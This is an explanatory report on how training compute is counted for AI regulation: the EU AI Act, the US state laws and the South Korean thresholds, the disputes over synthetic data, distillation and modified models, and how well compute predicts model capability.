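Many recent models use mixture-of-experts, a design in which the parameters include many specialised groups and each token passes through only a few of them. The chip performs no operations on the idle parameters, so N in the formula should include only the active ones. Trinity Large, one of the open models in *UberWeb*, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for any one token. It trained on 17 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth of the EU's threshold. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the threshold. The European Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but the Commission offers it only for dense models, where every parameter is active.

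### Which operations belong in the total

It is harder to agree on what counts as training. The European Commission uses a different definition for each of its thresholds. For the 10²³ threshold, a developer counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the AI Act refers to "cumulative" compute, and the Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute the same developer uses to modify the model later, since the Commission treats later versions as the same model. A model that starts below the threshold can therefore cross it through updates.

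Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule. The developer counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state.

The second question matters because generating training data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and 10¹¹ FLOP to train on the result. Counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of this compute. Erben and colleagues would count the search because the games reflected how well the program played at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

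The Frontier Model Forum's guidance dates from 2024. It covers fewer cases, and on several newer techniques it has no rule at all.

| | European Commission, for the 10²⁵ threshold | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Count it | Count it, but small items need no detailed record if they total under 20% | No specific rule |
| Synthetic data | Count its generation, including rejected samples, unless the data is public | Leave out its generation if the data is reusable | No rule |
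| Distillation | Leave out the training of the larger model | Leave out the training of a fixed larger model, but count running it | No rule |
| Reward models and other helpers | Leave out their training | Leave out their training if they stay fixed, and count it if the models train each other | No specific rule |
| Discarded experiments | Leave them out | Leave them out | Leave them out |
| Merged models | Count the training behind all the merged parameters | Count any shared base once, plus each model's own training, with an exception for mixtures of existing models | Count all of it if the parts are then trained together |

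Everyone leaves discarded experiments out of the count, even though they help improve the final model. A developer may try dozens of small training runs to find a good mix of data. The European Commission excludes such work when it improves the model only through what people learn from it, and Erben and colleagues compare it to general progress in the field. The exclusion is practical, because otherwise a developer would have to decide how much of last year's research went into this year's model. As a result, training compute is always less than the total compute a company used to develop the model.

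The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum also exclude recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the chips' work from 6N to 8N operations per token without training the model any further. An estimate based on total chip activity would include this extra work, so the developer has to subtract it.

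### The dispute over synthetic data

Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards cumulative compute, and the European Commission follows it. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the operations used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10.

Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate data that could also train other models, though they acknowledge that the recital suggests counting it. They argue that such data is a product in its own right, much like a dataset written by people. If the compute were counted, a company that generates its own data would report more than one that buys the same data. It's also difficult to tell from a dataset which parts a model wrote, let alone how many samples the developer rejected. UltraFeedback, a dataset they mention,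 drew on 17 models, many of them closed models whose compute isn't public.

The argument from reuse also applies to pre-trained base models, and nobody proposes to leave out the compute used to train those. The practical difficulties are more serious, especially when the data comes from another company's model. But a developer that generates data on its own chips can keep records of the compute it uses.

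*It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training small models entirely on synthetic text, shows what such records look like. The project logged every job on its cluster and found that generating text took 10,804 H100 hours, more than twice the 4,936 hours it spent on training. Of 16,044 hours in total, 6,145 went into producing the final dataset, and the rest was exploratory work. The Commission's rule for the 10²⁵ threshold would count the 6,145 hours if the dataset were private and none of them if it were public. Erben and colleagues would count none of the generation in either case. (At this scale no threshold is in danger. The paper estimates the final dataset at 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, on an assumed utilisation of 20%.)

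The paper also divides the compute used to create the dataset among the four models trained on it. The European Commission's annex doesn't address this, so it is unclear whether a developer that trains four models on one private dataset should count all of that compute toward each model or only a quarter of it.

For larger models, the dispute can decide which rules apply. Generating synthetic data for phi-4, which is known for using a lot of it, took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind staff. Suppose that generating private synthetic data took the same share for the leaner version of Heron, the invented model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. The Commission would count 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold, while Erben and colleagues would still count 9 × 10²⁴.

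The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell it from other public data. As written, the exemption also covers a developer's own synthetic data once it is public, so the makers of Heron could get back under the threshold by publishing their data. Most companies would probably rather accept the extra duties than give the data to their competitors.

### Learning from other models

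Distillation raises a similar problem. Suppose a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model has 20 billion active parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens, while the large model has 300 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training the small model takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the large model over the same 10 trillion tokens takes one forward pass per token, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much. Training the large model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

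The small model's training compute is therefore 1.2 × 10²⁴, 7.2 × 10²⁴ or 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on the rule. Erben and colleagues would choose the middle figure. The European Commission explicitly excludes only the training of the larger model, so its general rule seems to give the same figure.

Epoch AI objects that excluding the larger model's training leaves out much of what determines the small model's abilities. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one. But counting the large model's training again for every small model would soon place most small models above the threshold, including many far weaker than the original. If the large model is on the EU market, its developer already has duties for it. The exclusion matters most when a company keeps the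 large model to itself and sells only the small ones.

Epoch AI makes the same complaint about reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train them, although developers may generate millions of answers to train a good reward model, and the quality of its scores strongly affects what the main model learns.

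The rules also differ when developers combine existing models. If a developer averages several saved versions from one training run, the later versions already include the earlier compute, so there is nothing to add. If it merges models that started from the same base and then trained on different data, Erben and colleagues would count the base once and add the separate training of each. But if it uses existing models as the starting point for a mixture-of-experts model, they would count only the largest. Before any further training, a model built from ten models of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would then count as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Commission includes the compute used to produce all the parameters that go into the new model, which gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

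Erben and colleagues are surely right that combining ten similar models doesn't make the result ten times as capable. They concede that a developer could use the rule to hide compute, but have seen no evidence that anyone does. The Commission's version overstates the capability of such combined models but is much harder to exploit.

### When a stage is too small to see

Tülu 405B, a model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 405B, shows how little compute some useful stages take. After an initial round of fine-tuning, the institute trained the model on preferences:

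1. It collected a set of prompts.
2. The model and a pool of other models answered them.
3. Another capable model graded the answers.
4. The institute paired better answers with worse ones.
5. Training made the better answer in each pair more likely, using a fixed copy of the model as a reference point.

Erben and colleagues would count only the last step, because other developers could reuse the prompts, answers and grades. For a model with N parameters, that step takes 6N operations per token for the training pass and 2N per token to run the reference copy. With 405 billion parameters and about 150 million tokens, the total is 8 × 405 billion × 150 million, or roughly 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The original training took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 80,000 times as much.

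In the results that Erben and colleagues cite, preference training raised the average score across a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. They call this gain marginal, but warn that methods that use so little compute can considerably improve specific abilities, including some that matter for systemic risk. They would therefore let the authorities demand a separate count for any training stage, however small. That count probably wouldn't help much, because a regulator can't work out what changed in the model from a 0.001% increase in total compute. It would learn a good deal more by comparing the model's behaviour before and after the stage.

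Other post-training stages are larger. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's own fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of pre-training, although they had to guess the batch size. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, they estimate that post-training used around 20% of the compute budget. Post-training on that scale could easily push a model over a compute threshold.

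### The one-third rule for modified models

The European Commission uses compute as an indicator of when a company that modifies another's model has made a new one. If the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original, the company becomes the provider of the modified model and takes on a provider's legal duties. Its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must also notify the Commission and manage those risks.

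The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of extra text takes more operations for a larger model. If the threshold were a fixed number of operations, companies that modify large models would reach it after training on much less text than companies that modify small ones.

A third of the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the threshold for systemic risk. To use that much, a company would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion additional tokens. Tülu's preference training fell short of that by a factor of about 26,000. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

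The rule becomes much stricter when the modifying company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took. The company must instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it is an ordinary general-purpose model.

The difference could matter for a project like the one *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes. Thomson Reuters took Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further for legal, tax and journalistic work. The final training run lasted three weeks, and the team had at most 368 NVIDIA B200 chips at any time. If it used all of them throughout, and each did only as much computation per second as one of Meta's older H100s, the run used about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

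Qwen3.5-397B has 17 billion active parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the number *UberWeb* gives for the earlier Qwen3 models, the original training took 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The modification would then use about 7% of that compute, far below the limit of one third. But if Thomson Reuters couldn't make such an estimate, and the original counted as an ordinary general-purpose model, the limit would be 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the modification would use about eight times that amount. Whether Thomson Reuters becomes a provider could therefore depend on whether the Commission accepts a guess about Alibaba's token count.

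### No common method yet

Erben and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no standardised method existed for measuring training compute across different designs and training techniques, and there still isn't one. The European Commission's guidelines are the most detailed official attempt, but they aren't binding on developers, and the Commission has left its list of exclusions open-ended because techniques change quickly.

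Three papers from 2026 count training compute differently. *UberWeb* applies 6ND with active parameters and counts only the main training run. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* also includes the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning. *It's All Training* converts chip-hours to compute using an assumed utilisation, and leaves out the calls to a Google model that produced some of its material.

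Tolerances also differ. The Frontier Model Forum accepts arithmetic shortcuts that change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would let a developer leave up to 20% of its compute unitemised, and the European Commission allows an overall error of 30%.

Researchers and officials often use Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, which include pre-training and post-training but leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. The Commission's definition includes that compute, so a model that appears just below 10²⁵ FLOP in Epoch AI's figures could be above the threshold under the Commission's definition.

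## Where have laws set compute thresholds, and why there?

Most legal thresholds for AI models are 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose systemic risk. South Korea and several American states use 10²⁶, as the US federal government did until January 2025.

The federal threshold came first, in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report on very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. California then passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), where "frontier" refers to the most advanced models. New York followed with its RAISE Act and Illinois with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The three state laws are very similar in scope, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence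 Safety Measures Act* (2026), and Illinois largely modelled its law on the other two (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the threshold to be set by decree. Britain has no statutory threshold, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could regulate the running of models.

| Law | Adopted | Threshold | Duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
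|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, sign of a general-purpose model | Guidelines of July 2025 | 10²³ FLOP | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | June 2024 | 10²⁵ FLOP | The same, plus notification, model testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Same dates |
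| US Executive Order 14110, models | October 2023 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, computing clusters | October 2023 | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Reports on each cluster's location and total computing power | Revoked January 2025 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | December 2024 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Risk assessment and reduction over the model's life, incident management | In force since January 2026 |
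| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | 10²⁶ operations, with a $500 million revenue test for the heaviest duties | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, also a safety framework and risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | July 2026 | Modelled on California's, with the same revenue test | Similar to California's, plus audits | Takes effect January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

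In California, a developer that crosses the compute threshold takes on fairly few duties unless it also has high revenue. It must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering details such as the model's intended uses and supported languages, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly tell the state about risks from using its models internally. In the EU, compute alone triggers the full set of duties, however small the company.

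Illinois goes furthest of the three states because it will require large developers to hire an independent auditor to check their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

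### Why these figures

The European Commission has explained its lowest threshold in most detail. The AI Act's preamble treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose. Training compute reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of data, so the Commission could use one threshold instead of two. It chose 10²³ FLOP because that is typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a lot of data.

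The 10²³ FLOP threshold sets a high bar for "a lot" of training data. By the 6ND formula, a billion-parameter model needs about 17 trillion tokens to reach it, more than Meta used for Llama 3 405B, so many models of that size will fall below the threshold. The Commission proposed a different figure in its consultation, based partly on smaller models. It changed the figure because universities and non-profits had trained those models purely for research.

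The 10²³ FLOP figure is also only an indication, and what a model can do overrides it. A model that reaches the figure must still be able to generate text or speech, or to turn text into images or video. Even then, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP just to transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, because it does only one thing well. An unusually versatile model can be general-purpose with less than 10²³ FLOP.

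The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold has no comparable derivation. Erben and colleagues think lawmakers probably wanted to catch models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. Rough arithmetic supports this. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 A100 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would have reached 10²⁵ FLOP in 37 days. Leading training runs usually last two to four months, so the threshold was probably a little below the compute used to train GPT-4.

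No publicly known model had used 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed Executive Order 14110, so that threshold applied to the next generation of models. The threshold for biological models was 1,000 times lower because they need far less compute than general models and would have fallen below the general threshold. Both thresholds were provisional until the Commerce Department set technical conditions.

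The order set its threshold for clusters as a speed, 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at this threshold would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed, or 28 days at the 41% utilisation that Meta achieved. Reaching the threshold takes about 101,000 H100s at their ordinary 16-bit peak, so the first cluster with 100,000 H100s, which xAI completed in Memphis in July 2024, would have fallen 1% short. But the order covered "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying a number format, and about 25,000 H100s would have been enough at the highest 8-bit speed that NVIDIA lists.

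California kept the order's figure and its phrase about integer or floating-point operations. In the text AGORA reproduces, legislators say they aim to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledge that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

### Notifying the EU, and arguing back

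A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ threshold or of learning that it will. Because developers reserve their chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission without delay. Otherwise, it must keep tracking the model's compute, including later updates, and notify the Commission if the total reaches the threshold.

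The notification can still arrive after training has started. If the makers of Heron, the invented model with a 42-day training run, finished their estimate the day before the run began, the deadline would fall almost a third of the way through. Erben and colleagues would prefer a first notice three to four weeks before training, a fuller one when training ends, and another once the model is final. They accept that the first notice would contain little information about risk, since the model wouldn't exist yet.

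If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model as posing systemic risk anyway and fine the company. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

A developer can contest the presumption when it notifies. It has two possible arguments:

1. **The model isn't capable enough.** The developer tries to show that the model does not match the most advanced models. It should include benchmark results, or forecasts if the model is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture and how the developer prepared the data.
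2. **The model is capable but poses no systemic risk.** This is harder, because the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason. It treats them as part of managing a risk that still exists.

The developer bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially.

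This procedure starts with an input, compute, but the final decision depends on how the model behaves. A developer that notifies before training can offer only forecasts of that behaviour, and its best evidence may not exist until months after it had to notify.

The first argument should also get easier to make over time if the threshold stays at 10²⁵, because the Commission treats "most advanced" as a moving standard and will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model just over the line in 2023 was near the frontier, but a similar one today may be far behind. California's law does not allow this argument, since it defines any broadly trained, general-purpose model above 10²⁶ operations as a frontier model, even if the model turns out to be mediocre.

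### California's test for a definition

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year and recommend changes. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the department accepted public comments until June 2026. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, California's early choices, including which companies to cover, will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

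The department must consider how simple a definition is to apply, whether developers can tell before training or deployment if it covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

Training compute does well on the first criterion, at least for a planned run, but less well when a model crosses the threshold through later fine-tuning, which California also counts. The arithmetic is simple, but the definition leaves gaps. SB 53 includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but it doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation, so a developer near the threshold would have to guess how to treat them. Training compute does worst on verification, because an outsider needs chip records or model details that companies tend to keep secret.

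Revenue does better on all three. A company knows what it earned last year, and its accountants have usually checked the figure. But revenue doesn't measure anything about a particular model, and a test based only on revenue would miss a laboratory with billions in funding and no product.

A capability test does worst on the first criterion, because there is no model to test before training. Its performance on the other two depends on the test. A public benchmark with a pass mark is fairly simple, and outsiders with access to the model can repeat it, but they can't repeat the federal government's classified test of cyber capabilities.

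These criteria favour compute over capability tests, but they mostly concern convenience. A definition could satisfy all three and still select the wrong models. SB 53 also calls for a definition that applies to models "at the frontier", which leaves the department to decide what to do when the most convenient measure no longer identifies those models.

### Whether the line should move

Erben and colleagues ask whether a compute threshold is meant to alert regulators to the newest and most powerful models or to cover every model above a fixed level of capability. The threshold has to rise as training runs grow if it is meant to find the newest models, but it has to fall if it is meant to cover a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms reach that level with less compute.

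The EU AI Act fits the first aim better, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But it also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary in response to changes "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient chips are a reason to raise it, because they let more companies cross it.

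Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. They expected the lower threshold to catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and the regulator can properly examine only a limited number. Their projections of the cumulative number of models above 10²⁵, for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007.

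A range that wide is nearly useless for deciding how many staff to hire. But it supports the recommendation, because even 25 is more than the 10 to 20 leading models that Erben and colleagues think regulators should focus on.

Another suggestion is to tie the threshold to the frontier, for example by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, as it did between 2018 and 2024, the threshold would have to rise tenfold every 17 to 20 months. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing it twice a year. This approach would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would also free developers from their duties for a model simply because someone else had trained one with more compute.

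Several techniques give regulators a reason to lower the thresholds instead. Ansari notes that none of the thresholds counts inference compute. In his example, a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model makes many attempts or reasons for longer when answering. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ would cover such a model, but also many ordinary ones. Ansari would instead keep training thresholds as a first screen and add separate rules for inference. Erben and colleagues add that a lower threshold might need a cut-off date so that it didn't cover old models.

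EU law provides remedies for a threshold set too low or too high. Developers of unremarkable models above the threshold can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. Raising the threshold therefore moves work from companies to the regulator, which must find the dangerous models itself. That may be worthwhile if the alternative is hundreds of notifications.

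The EU's compute threshold was still 10²⁵ in late July 2026. In February, the Commission included a review of the threshold in its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July, delayed other parts of the Act but didn't change the threshold.

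### The American dispute over 10²⁵

In the United States, the debate is over where a new federal law should set its threshold. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), proposed in June, would cover developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, if those developers also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending condition would cover well-funded laboratories that have no product.

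Anthropic bases these criteria on its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires. It thinks that amount may fall and that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic had earlier suggested a lower revenue cut-off, around $100 million, in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*.

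In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress, where members were also working on rival proposals, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, objected to the bill's compute threshold. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but argued that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

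Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, putting the leading models at around 10²⁷ FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold, and arguing that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He also wrote that a start-up that fine-tunes an open model of 10²⁵ FLOP "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime", as quoted in OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. He accused Anthropic of trying to use regulation against its competitors.

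His figure for the frontier is plausible. If the best models in 2023 were trained with a little over 10²⁵ FLOP, growth of four to five times a year would multiply that by 64 to 125 in three years.

The objection about start-ups depends on whether the bill keeps both of the framework's conditions. If it does, a start-up with modest revenue and spending is exempt whatever model it fine-tunes. If it drops the financial condition, Sacks is right that the law would reach far beyond the leading companies. In either case, the bill could protect fine-tuners by following California's law, which defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, the required amount of compute. That definition seems to exclude a company that makes small changes to someone else's model.

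With both conditions in place, a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would exclude few companies that meet the financial condition and want to train a large model. A run of that size costs about $12.5 million at the speed and rental price used earlier, which a company with $500 million in AI revenue can easily afford. Coverage would therefore depend mainly on the financial condition. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the same calculation gives $1.25 billion, so the compute threshold would exclude most companies even without a revenue test.

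A threshold of 10²⁷ would also exempt large companies whose models use a tenth as much compute as the leaders' models. Based on past growth, the leaders used that much about a year and a half earlier. Whether to exempt such models depends on whether they are still dangerous. Sacks wants the threshold to move with the frontier, while Anthropic wants it to follow an estimate of danger, which doesn't rise just because other models get bigger.

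Anthropic has been more willing to discuss other parts of the bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, responded to critics in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He listed four main criticisms, and the compute line wasn't among them. (He did discuss "risk thresholds", but these are levels of harm, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.)

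The outcome could also change California's threshold. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to align its recommended definitions with any federal ones, as far as the law's purposes allow. If Congress chose 10²⁵, the department might have to recommend lowering the state's threshold from 10²⁶ to match.

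## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

Training compute predicts quite accurately how well a language model will guess the next token in a text. It predicts particular skills, such as hacking or chemistry, less accurately. It also predicts overall capability less well than it did when lawmakers chose their thresholds.

### What scaling laws predict

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and recorded each one's loss on text it had not seen. The loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens in that text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

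The loss fell along smooth curves, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude. When a developer split compute sensibly between a bigger model and more data, the loss was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined this in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with N parameters and D training tokens:

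L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is an estimate of the error no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows.

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Each model took between 5 and 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of less than 3%. But Chinchilla scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, which a regulator who saw only the compute would not have expected.

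Developers still rely on loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the company's internal measurements of loss on its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

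### Why single skills are harder to predict

Nobody could predict those abilities from the curve. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with any given skill. A model could therefore become much better at chemistry with hardly any change in its average loss.

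Another reason is that many tasks require every step in a series to be correct. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a ten-step task 11% of the time. At 95% per step, that rises to 60%. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden jump on the whole task.

Multiple-choice tests add a further complication because loss depends only on the probability the model gives the right answer, while the score also depends on how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong ones. A model that gives the right answer 40% gets the question right if three wrong answers have 20% each, but gets it wrong if one of them has 50%.

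Forecasts from small models to larger ones have had mixed success. Researchers who extrapolated to models with 7 and 13 billion parameters came within 2 percentage points on four benchmarks, but missed by an average of 6.9 points on four others. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods for forecasting the performance of agents, which carry out tasks using tools. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted a measure of general ability and used it to predict the score.

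### Better algorithms

The curves also shift as training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives the standard historical estimate. It analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a wide 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and leaves it there for three years. If the compute needed for a given result halves every h months, efficiency improves over that time by a factor of 2^(36/h).

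| Halving time | Compute needed after three years to match the original 10²⁵ model | Compute that a new 10²⁵ model would have needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10²³ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10²² | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |

At the central estimate, a developer can stay just under the threshold after three years and still train a model that would have needed 23 times as much compute three years earlier. At the fast end of the range, training a model as good as the original would by then take less compute than even the EU's 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models.

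The table assumes that efficiency gains reduce the compute needed by the same proportion at every scale, which is probably too simple. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the gains to specific inventions. They attributed most of them to the transformer replacing an older design, the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with compute. If much of the progress is of this kind, small training runs benefit less than large ones, and the compute needed to reproduce old capabilities falls more slowly than the table implies.

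Estimates for 2026 are rougher. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), guesses that pre-training methods that became available in 2026 are equivalent to using about three times as much compute. That is close to the old average of 2.8 times a year, but it's an outsider's reading of a few published loss curves. Pachocki reports that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's latest models, and thinks an "avalanche" of pre-training advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. If that happens, halving times from 2012 to 2023 will be a poor guide to later progress.

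### Post-training

Post-training can greatly improve a model without changing its pre-training loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in December 2026 in reply to Pachocki, who wants developers to agree on common limits based partly on loss. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from IT之家, gives Kaplan's figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one number, created by the research group Epoch AI.

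| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their capability scores are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-best score, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before stopping o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

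In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. Pre-training has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the industry's best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

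These comparisons are more direct evidence against pre-training loss as a predictor of what a model can do than against training compute. The laws in California and the EU include compute used for reinforcement learning in the total, so o3 would have a higher total than GPT-4o even though their pre-training losses match. The size of the difference is not public.

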